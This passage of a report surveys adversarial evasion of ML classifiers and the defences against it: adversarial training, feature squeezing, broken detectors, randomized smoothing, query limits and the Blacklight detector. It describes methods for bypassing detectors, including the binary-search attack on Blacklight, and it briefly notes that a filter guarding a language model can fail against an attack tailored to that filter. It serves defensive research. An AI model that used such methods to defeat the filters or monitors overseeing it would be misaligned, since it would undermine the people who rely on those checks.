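2. Use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and move the pixel two brightness steps that way. If it ends up more than 8 steps from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
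3. Do step 2 seven times in all.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels, then take the next batch.

Each update needs seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the model, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

A simple example shows why adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose a classifier adds up one strong feature, typically +5 for a genuine input and −5 for a fake, and 100 weak ones, typically +0.1 and −0.1. It accepts anything above 0. A typical fake scores −15, but an attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.5 can raise that to 35.5. If the classifier uses only the strong feature, the fake scores −5 and the attacker can raise it only to −4.5. Adversarial training therefore pushes the classifier to ignore the weak features. But those features do help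 distinguish genuine inputs from fakes, so without them the classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is unclear.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy without an attack from 95.2% to 87.3%. The strongest attack tested, which took 20 steps instead of seven, cut it further to 45.8%. Handwritten digits were much easier, with 98.8% accuracy without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest one.

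The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained on large changes made in a single step, the networks learned to recognise that narrow set of changes and could not resist attacks that took several steps. The network also has to be large, because small ones trained against the strong attack ended up putting every image in the same class.

Even a well-trained network resists only the changes in the set S. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested a digit classifier trained on changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Its accuracy fell to 14.84% when the test allowed changes of 0.4. A sticker or a rotated picture can lie much further outside S. The retrained age checks have a similar limit, because their tests covered only the four disguises used in training.

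### Robust accuracy and its price in 2026

Papers on hardened models usually report the model's ordinary and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same design could achieve without hardening. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies that figure for 186 models from a public leaderboard. The last column of the table shows the average loss of ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an unhardened model of the same or a similar design.

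| Images and limit on changes | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, has 1,000. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only exact matches, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

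The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of images under attack. In 2017 the figure under attack was 45.8%, with the same limit on how much an attacker could change each image and an easier standard test. The model still misclassifies about a quarter of images when an attacker makes changes that most people would hardly notice. The leaderboard's models date from 2024 or earlier, so unlisted ones may do better.

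Whether this model is worth using depends on how many inputs are attacks. The best ordinary model is right on 99.5% of unaltered images, 5.9 points more than the hardened one. If it fails on every altered image and all errors cost the same, the hardened model comes out ahead only when attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs:

5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28) = 0.073

Few services receive that many attacks, but the required share falls when an attack does more damage than an ordinary error, as in Raff and colleagues' calculation.

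More computing power may not close the gap soon. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted curves to many training runs and estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% in a small test, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer matched their labels. With the methods of 2024, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and a better training method could make it obsolete.

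Outside image recognition, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that adversarial training cut the average success rate of attacks on network intrusion detectors from 56% to 25%. That is a reduction of about 55%, not the 44.46% the paper gives, which is roughly the share of successful attacks that remained. The benefit varied between attacks, and the average covers only the attacks tested.

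### Looking for signs of alteration

A detector of altered inputs leaves the original classifier unchanged and tries to reject suspicious inputs. Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing, which simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The method relies on the fact that most small changes to an image carry no information a classifier needs.

One way to squeeze an image is to allow fewer brightness levels. Suppose three pixels have values of 0.05, 0.49 and 0.93, and an attacker changes them to 0.04, 0.51 and 0.91. If the system rounds each value to the nearest 0.25, both versions become 0, 0.5 and 1. Another way is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and so removes isolated specks.

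The classifier then gives its probabilities for the original image and the squeezed one, and the system adds up the differences:

score = Σ |p(original)ᵢ − p(squeezed)ᵢ|

If an unaltered picture of a cat is rated 90% cat and 10% dog before squeezing, and 85% cat and 15% dog after, the score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. If an altered picture is rated 5% cat and 95% dog before squeezing, and 80% cat and 20% dog after, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The system rejects images that score above a threshold, which was about 1.14 for CIFAR-10.

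Xu and colleagues tested squeezing against eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. It caught 98% of the successful attacks on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, and wrongly rejected 4%, 5% and 8% of unaltered images. It did worst against one of the oldest and crudest attacks, catching only 21% of its successes on CIFAR-10, because that attack makes larger changes, which survive squeezing.

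He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested squeezing against an attacker who knows about it. During the search, their program checked that each altered image still fooled the classifier after squeezing. It succeeded on every test image from CIFAR-10. Reducing the colour depth meant the changes had to be about four times as large, but they were still too small to see. Smoothing didn't require larger changes.

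Xu and colleagues replied that their latest detector used a much stricter threshold. Against it, the same attack succeeded on 68% of digits when the attacker accepted any wrong answer, and on 24% to 44% when the attacker wanted a particular one. Many of these digits looked obviously tampered with. When the researchers limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 of the brightness range, the attack succeeded 1% of the time or less. They also varied the rounding point at random, which cut the 68% success rate to 17%, but an attack prepared against three rounding points at once raised it again to 46.5%.

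That argument for squeezing covers only digits, where rounding every pixel to black or white does little harm. It also depends on which attacks the researchers tried. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the combined detector on both digits and CIFAR-10 by running existing attacks at stronger settings, with little visible distortion.

### How published defences broke

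Feature squeezing was one of many defences that looked strong until somebody attacked them directly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know they were in use. Against an attacker who knew about them, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little and two helped only on simple images.

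The attack treats the detector as one more thing to fool. It looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

|x′ − x|² + c × ℓ(x′)

The first term is the size of the change. The second term, ℓ, is low only when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants and the detector raises no alarm. The weight c sets the balance between the two terms.

One of the ten defences gave the classifier an extra class, "adversarial", and trained it to put altered images there. This defence caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not take it into account. When Carlini and Wagner included the extra class in ℓ, every attack succeeded, with changes only 10% larger on average. The 2026 intrusion detectors also have an extra class for altered attacks, so they are worth testing the same way.

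A defence can also look strong because it disables the attack used to test it. Suppose a classifier rounds a reading to the nearest whole number and accepts 3 or more, and a fake has a reading of 2.2. Changing the reading slightly, to 2.19 or 2.21, leaves the rounded value at 2, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack fails because it has no direction to follow. The tester records a success for the defence, even though raising the reading by only 0.3, to 2.5, would get the fake accepted. An attacker can find this change by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, or by using a surrogate model or queries.

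Athalye and colleagues called this problem obfuscated gradients, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They developed attacks for three versions of it and examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The attacks got around seven of them. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. Some designers meant their defence to be combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that survived.

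After that, designers more often tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but many of those attacks were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the designers had tested all of them this way. AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks, made obvious weaknesses harder to overlook. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 hardened models and found that the robust accuracy reported for most of them was over 10 points too high. AutoAttack isn't designed around any particular defence, though, so a defence that scores well may still be vulnerable to a tailored attack. Similarly, a filter that guards a language model may block every known attack but fail against one written with that filter in mind.

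### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no change within a certain distance can alter the decision. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and classifies them all. Its answer is the class that comes up most often. The guarantee covers every change smaller than

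R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, measured as its standard deviation, on a scale where pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The winning class comes up with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

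R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof considers the worst classifier that would still give these probabilities, which turns out to be one with a straight boundary. If an attacker moves the image a distance d directly towards that boundary, the winning class's probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A change of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote is tied. A real network may hold out longer, but nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

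R is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An R of 0.64 would let the attacker change one colour value in the image by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each. If the attacker changed every value in a typical ImageNet picture equally, each could change by less than half a step.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. The table shows the best results on ImageNet, grouped by noise level. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee that extends at least to the stated radius.

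| Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at a radius of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1, 19% at a radius of 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at a radius of 3 |

The system also has to run the classifier many times for each image. It can only estimate pA and pB from these runs, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the operator can reduce with more runs. Within the certified radius, an adaptive attack has no better chance of success than any other, which is an advantage over the defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye broke.

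Most of the disguises in this report fall far outside any such radius. Suppose a child's drawn-on beard darkens 5,000 pixels by 100 brightness steps in each of the three colours. The distance between the original and altered images is √15,000 × 100/255, or about 48, which is 75 times the radius in the worked example. Noise strong enough to cover that distance would make the face unrecognisable.

Smoothing guarantees that similar readings get the same decision, but that decision can be wrong. If a slug made from a new alloy gives the same readings as a genuine coin, a smoothed acceptor will reliably accept it, along with other slugs whose readings differ slightly. The guarantee also doesn't cover malware because, as Carlini notes in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, limits on the size of a change don't matter there.

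### Features that are costly to fake

Against disguises like these, the operator can choose features that are hard to change, such as a coin's conductivity. This works only if the evader can't compensate with an easier change elsewhere. A coin acceptor requires every reading to fall inside its window, so a slug with the wrong conductivity fails even if its diameter is right. If a classifier adds up its evidence instead, an evader can offset a bad reading on one feature with good readings on others.

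Suppose a detector blocks files with 6 or more points. It gives 3 points for having no fonts, 3 for having no metadata and 4 for contacting an unknown server. A malicious file with all three features scores 10. Its author can add fonts and metadata in a few minutes, which lowers the score to 4 without changing the harmful part. If the detector instead blocked every file that contacted an unknown server, the author would have to redesign the attack, which might take days. But the detector would also block harmless files that contact an unknown server, which used to pass if they had both fonts and metadata.

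An automatic training procedure keeps any feature that improves accuracy on past files, even if an attacker could easily change it. Evans therefore argues that designers still need to understand the problem themselves.

A designer who can't remove the features that attackers can easily change can instead build the detector so that adding content to a file may raise its suspicion score but never lower it. Padding a detected file with harmless pages then can't get it through. This rule would have blocked the evolved files that fooled Hidost by addition alone, as long as it had caught the originals. It would not necessarily have blocked the rest, whose changes included deletions or replacements. The detector also can no longer treat any added content as evidence that a file is harmless, so it will probably reject more unusual but harmless files.

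How hard a feature is to fake also changes over time. A recipient's personal vocabulary became a much weaker protection against spam once software could look up some of it. And a feature helps only if honest people already have it. A good sending record is hard for a spammer to build, but a new business doesn't have one either.

### Combining several models

If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. This holds for random errors, but an attacker looks for inputs that all three miss.

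Warren He and colleagues tested this by combining three detectors that different researchers had designed separately. Fooling all three took barely larger changes to an image than fooling the strongest one alone. Images altered to fool one defence also tended to fool the others.

The geometry of transfer suggests why combining similar models adds so little. Suppose two models have equally strong gradients at an angle θ. An attacker who wants to lower both scores by the same amount can move in the direction halfway between, and needs a change

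1 / cos(θ/2)

times as large as for one model. If the gradients point the same way, the second model adds nothing. At 90 degrees, where a small change aimed at one model has no effect on the other, the attacker still needs a change only 1.41 times as large. The second model makes a big difference only when the gradients nearly oppose each other, so that a change that helps against one hurts against the other.

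With the PDF detectors, it also matters which one the attacker targets first. Files evolved to fool PDFrate almost never fooled Hidost, so adding Hidost to PDFrate would have stopped nearly all of them. But most files evolved to fool Hidost also fooled PDFrate, so an attacker who knew about both could target Hidost first and get most files past both with no extra work.

Combining models can also recover some ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared 98 CIFAR-10 models under the limit of 8 steps. The one that came closest to the best ordinary model combined a hardened classifier with an unhardened one, but it was still 4.27 points less accurate.

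## Defences around the classifier

An operator can also change the system around the classifier, for example by hiding the rule, limiting the number of tries or sending doubtful cases to a person. Most of these measures delay or turn away some honest users.

### Keeping the rule secret

The main argument for secrecy is that an attacker who knows less has to work harder. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, point out that an attacker with a model's internal settings can calculate its gradient directly, while one who can only send queries has to estimate it, which usually takes many more attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence is worth having even if it works only against poorly informed attackers, because most real attackers are poorly informed.

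An operator can hide its response to an attacker as well as the rule it uses to detect one. Stein and colleagues describe how Facebook let a suspected phishing account keep seeing its own messages while hiding them from the intended victims. The phisher then had no obvious reason to change anything.

The classic objection to relying on secrecy comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy steals the system. Only the key should need to be secret, because users can easily change it. Designers may still keep the system secret, but they should assume the enemy has a copy. The objection applies strongly to classifiers, because attackers can learn their rules by querying them or examining copies of the product. An operator who relies on secrecy may also never hear about a weakness that outside reviewers would have found. After a leak,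 retraining may not help much, because inputs that fooled the old model will often fool the new one.

A good cipher stays safe when everything except its key is public, but a classifier has no equivalent of a key, and publishing a neural network gives attackers its gradient. According to Evtimov and colleagues, building models that are safe to publish is an unsolved research problem. For now, Kerckhoffs's principle is more useful for testing classifiers than for deciding what to publish. The operator should test the system against an attacker who knows everything about it, but can still keep the details private.

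The people the rule judges have a different claim to openness, because a wrong rejection hurts them most and they may be the only ones who know the fact that would correct it. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the European Union's highest court, the explanation she receives must let her understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority to assess, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

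Secrecy can even make the classifier less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the increase in error the "price of opacity". In the earlier example of six people with true scores from 7 to 12, a published pass mark of 12 got every decision right, because the deserving people at 10 and 11 bought the points they needed. If the operator hides the mark and everyone guesses that it is 10, the people at 10 and 11 buy nothing and fail, so two decisions are wrong instead of none. Those at 8 and 9 waste money on points that don't help them.

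That argument is strongest where honest people have to do something to pass, as in credit scoring. It is weaker for spam filters, because honest senders usually get through without knowing the rule. But a sender whose genuine mail disappears still needs some way to find out.

### Limiting trial and error

The simplest limit is a cap on each account's queries. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) tested several attacks that needed about 1,200 queries to alter one small photograph enough to fool the classifier. At 100 queries a day, such an attack would take 12 days from one account or one day from 12 accounts. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator controls the creation of new accounts. The cap also hinders honest customers with large jobs, such as a museum labelling its archive.

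The system can also return misleading scores. In many attacks, the attacker tracks how far the correct label's score leads the runner-up's and keeps any change that shrinks the lead. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022) proposed altering the reported lead without changing the label. In one version, the reported lead rises as the true lead falls within each band of values. If the bands are 10 points wide, an attacker who cuts the true lead from 27 to 24 sees the reported lead rise from 23 to 26.

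An attacker can beat this version by keeping the changes that seem to make things worse. A later version mixed stretches that run forwards with stretches that run backwards. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated that too with an attack that switches direction whenever progress stalls, which cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. They propose switching between the two directions at such short intervals that the attacker can't tell which applies. This resisted attack better in their tests, but it does nothing against attacks that use only the label. All of these schemes give honest customers the right label, though the altered scores could mislead those who use them to decide which cases need a second look.

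Giving random answers to suspicious queries can help an attacker. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) notes that someone who submits the same picture twice might get a wrong label the second time, and so evade the classifier without changing the picture. An honest customer whose query looks suspicious would also get a wrong answer.

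### Detecting runs of similar queries

A person searching for an evasion usually submits many slightly different versions of one input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search instead of examining each input separately. Their detector compared each query with earlier ones from the same account, but an attacker can change accounts. In an example from Li and colleagues, the detector banned an account after about 50 queries, the attacker moved to another, and 322 of 328 queries still got answers.

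Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, compares queries from all accounts together. It works as follows:

1. Round the picture's pixel values coarsely, using a secret random value so that attackers can't predict the result.
2. Slide a window of 20 or 50 values along the picture and calculate a hash of each stretch.
3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Refuse the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any earlier query.

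Rounding removes most small changes, and a change that survives alters only the hashes of the stretches that contain it, so two slightly different versions of a picture still share most of their fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without it, most of the attacks on ImageNet photographs succeeded at least 93% of the time. Blacklight wrongly refused 0.37% of a million ordinary ImageNet pictures and 1.74% of frames from online videos, which naturally resemble one another. It refuses single queries instead of banning accounts, so a mistake does little harm to an honest customer. Even so, a service that handled 300 million pictures a day, the figure Li and colleagues give for Facebook, would wrongly refuse about 1.1 million of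 them daily at the lower rate.

Feng and colleagues broke Blacklight the following year. The attacker learns from each refusal that two queries were too similar, and can use a binary search to find the smallest change that Blacklight lets through. The attacker then makes changes of about that size, trying a different one after each refusal. On ImageNet, six attacks adapted this way succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time. The extra queries would cost from under $1 to about $18 per altered picture. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on another image collection, and every attack tested still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

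Newer attacks may not need to probe the detector first. Liu and colleagues' attack on live image services took about 20 queries, and they also made a version that varies its queries at random. The detector Blacklight caught none of the attacks by this version, although it caught at least 95% of attempts by each rival method.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that also uses the order of the answers. An attacker sends similar images and chooses each one according to the last score, which leaves a pattern in the scores. A security camera also sends similar images, but it doesn't choose them by score. The detector can therefore apply a looser test of similarity and use the pattern to clear honest users. It caught all the attack sequences in the main test and remained effective against Feng and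 colleagues' method. It wrongly flagged at most 6% of honest sequences, compared with 42% for another leading detector.

Those percentages are for whole sequences, so they aren't comparable with Blacklight's figures for single pictures. A 6% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one sequence in 1,000 comes from an attacker, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for each attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate, and better tuning can't raise detection above those limits.

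Similarity between queries is a less reliable sign of an attack on a malware classifier, because two versions of a program can differ a great deal and still do the same thing. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attacks evaded earlier query detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded the paper's own detector, which looks for more than similarity, at most about 18% of the time. None of these detectors can detect an attack that someone prepares on a surrogate model and submits once.

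### Facebook's layers

Limits on queries work better when combined with other checks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a four-layer system. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer uses both learned classifiers and other techniques, such as fixed rules. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

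Running the cheap checks before the deep model saves money. If the deep model costs one cent per message, running it on a million messages would cost $10,000, but only $100 if the cheap checks settle 99% of them first. The early checks also make the deep model harder to study, because a spammer who needs thousands of test messages to learn its weaknesses will probably hit a volume limit long before finding them.

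Attackers also can't easily tell which layer stopped them. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so Apruzzese and colleagues call the system "invisible". They write that only a small portion of malicious actions get past it, and with huge effort, but they don't publish a rate. One of them worked at Facebook's parent company, which gave the group access that outsiders lack, so the claim is hard to check.

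Each extra layer adds mistakes that affect honest users. If four layers each wrongly block 0.5% of genuine messages and their errors are independent, together they block about 2% of them.

Facebook later added a classifier for abusive accounts that had escaped its other checks. *Deep Entity Classification* describes how it uses data about the accounts connected to a suspect as well as the suspect itself. A spammer can write a convincing profile in minutes but can't easily control how hundreds of other people behave. New users with few connections presumably give the classifier less evidence that they are genuine.

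### Securing a product already in use

Evtimov and colleagues had full access to learned systems with millions of users, and tried to break them. The weaknesses they found often lay in the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. For example, if the first model fails to reject an invalid input, the next one may process something it was never designed to handle. A more accurate model wouldn't fix this. The researchers recommend having several models check one another and stopping an invalid input at the first check it fails.

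They also noticed that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system. They suggest that a system stop accepting inputs and stop revealing answers after several failed attempts, much as a coin acceptor can narrow its window after a near miss. A lockout slows a determined attacker, but it also shuts out honest people whom the classifier recognises poorly.

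In video, physical disguises that fooled a model in one frame often failed in the next, so rapid changes in the model's output can be a warning sign. The operator can also make the input harder to fake, which is the purpose of signed capture in identity checks.

Updating a model could also be slow because other programs relied on its stored results, so engineers had to keep the old version running until the new one had processed enough data. Known weaknesses could therefore remain for long periods. Evtimov and colleagues found it faster to leave the model unchanged and put separate guards in front of it, which engineers could replace as soon as they learned of a new attack. But the guards are often classifiers too, and the ones the researchers saw were less robust than the models they protected. The researchers don't name the products or give success rates, so their advice rests more on experience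 than on measurement.

### Monitoring, retraining and human review

Monitoring detects attacks only after they have begun, so some people are harmed first. Stein and colleagues describe a phishing campaign that grew as it captured more accounts. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and then began returning accounts to their owners, and the volume of messages fell. A sudden rise in similar messages is easy to notice, but a single carefully prepared fake application submitted to a bank causes no such rise.

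User reports help catch cases that automatic monitoring misses. Attackers can file false reports, so Facebook limited how many each person could make and gave more weight to reports from people whose earlier ones had proved reliable.

Once the operator has examples of an attack, they can retrain the classifier quickly so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that detectors that keep changing are especially hard to evade for this reason. But if the operator retrains too hastily on a mislabelled batch of examples, the new version can reject honest users.

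Human review suits cases that the classifier labels with low confidence, but it is slow and expensive. In July 2022, one security company's phishing detector marked 9,000 pages as uncertain. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 750 hours, or a month's work for nearly five people. Facebook's system made 25 billion checks a day in early 2011. If it had sent one in 10,000 to a person, reviewers would have had 2.5 million cases a day. Honest customers have to wait for their cases to be reviewed, and reviewers never see the fakes that the classifier accepts with confidence.

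Reviewers also make many mistakes. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and in a further test they did no better than students. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers and found that people were right about 56% of the time on average, which was not clearly better than guessing.

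People are better at noticing things that the classifier doesn't measure. A cashier who looks closely can read the country's name on a coin, and anyone watching an age check would notice a Santa beard. Human review therefore helps most against crude tricks that exploit these gaps, and least against a synthetic face designed to be convincing to people.

### Legal penalties

The law can punish evasion even when it succeeds. In the United States, section 491 of Title 18 of the federal code makes it a crime to use a slug in a vending machine with intent to defraud, with up to a year in prison. The same section covers people who make or sell slugs when they know, or have reason to believe, that buyers may use them for fraud. Prosecuting suppliers makes sense because one supplier can equip many users who could not have made the slugs themselves. Section 1028A of the same title adds two years in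 prison when someone uses another person's identity while committing certain serious crimes, including bank fraud.

Britain's Vehicle Excise and Registration Act 1994 makes it an offence to drive with an obscured number plate. The police don't have to prove that a camera misread the plate, and an officer can see a cover that stops a camera from reading it. An honest driver with a muddy plate could also face a charge, but has a defence if they took all reasonably practicable steps to keep it readable.

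How much these penalties deter people depends on the chance of getting caught. If a slug buys a $2 drink and each use carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $5,000 fine, the expected penalty is 50 cents, which is less than the $2 saved. Japan's experience with altered won coins fits this reasoning. Police were making arrests by 1997, but the fraud was still widespread in 1999 and fell sharply only after Japan redesigned its 500-yen coin. Nobody knows how much worse the fraud would have been without the arrests.

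Penalties have even less effect on a fraudster abroad whom the police can't identify, or on a child who uses an eyebrow pencil to look older. Australia's under-16s law puts the duty on the platforms instead, so they pay for the checks, and adults who want an account may have to prove their age.
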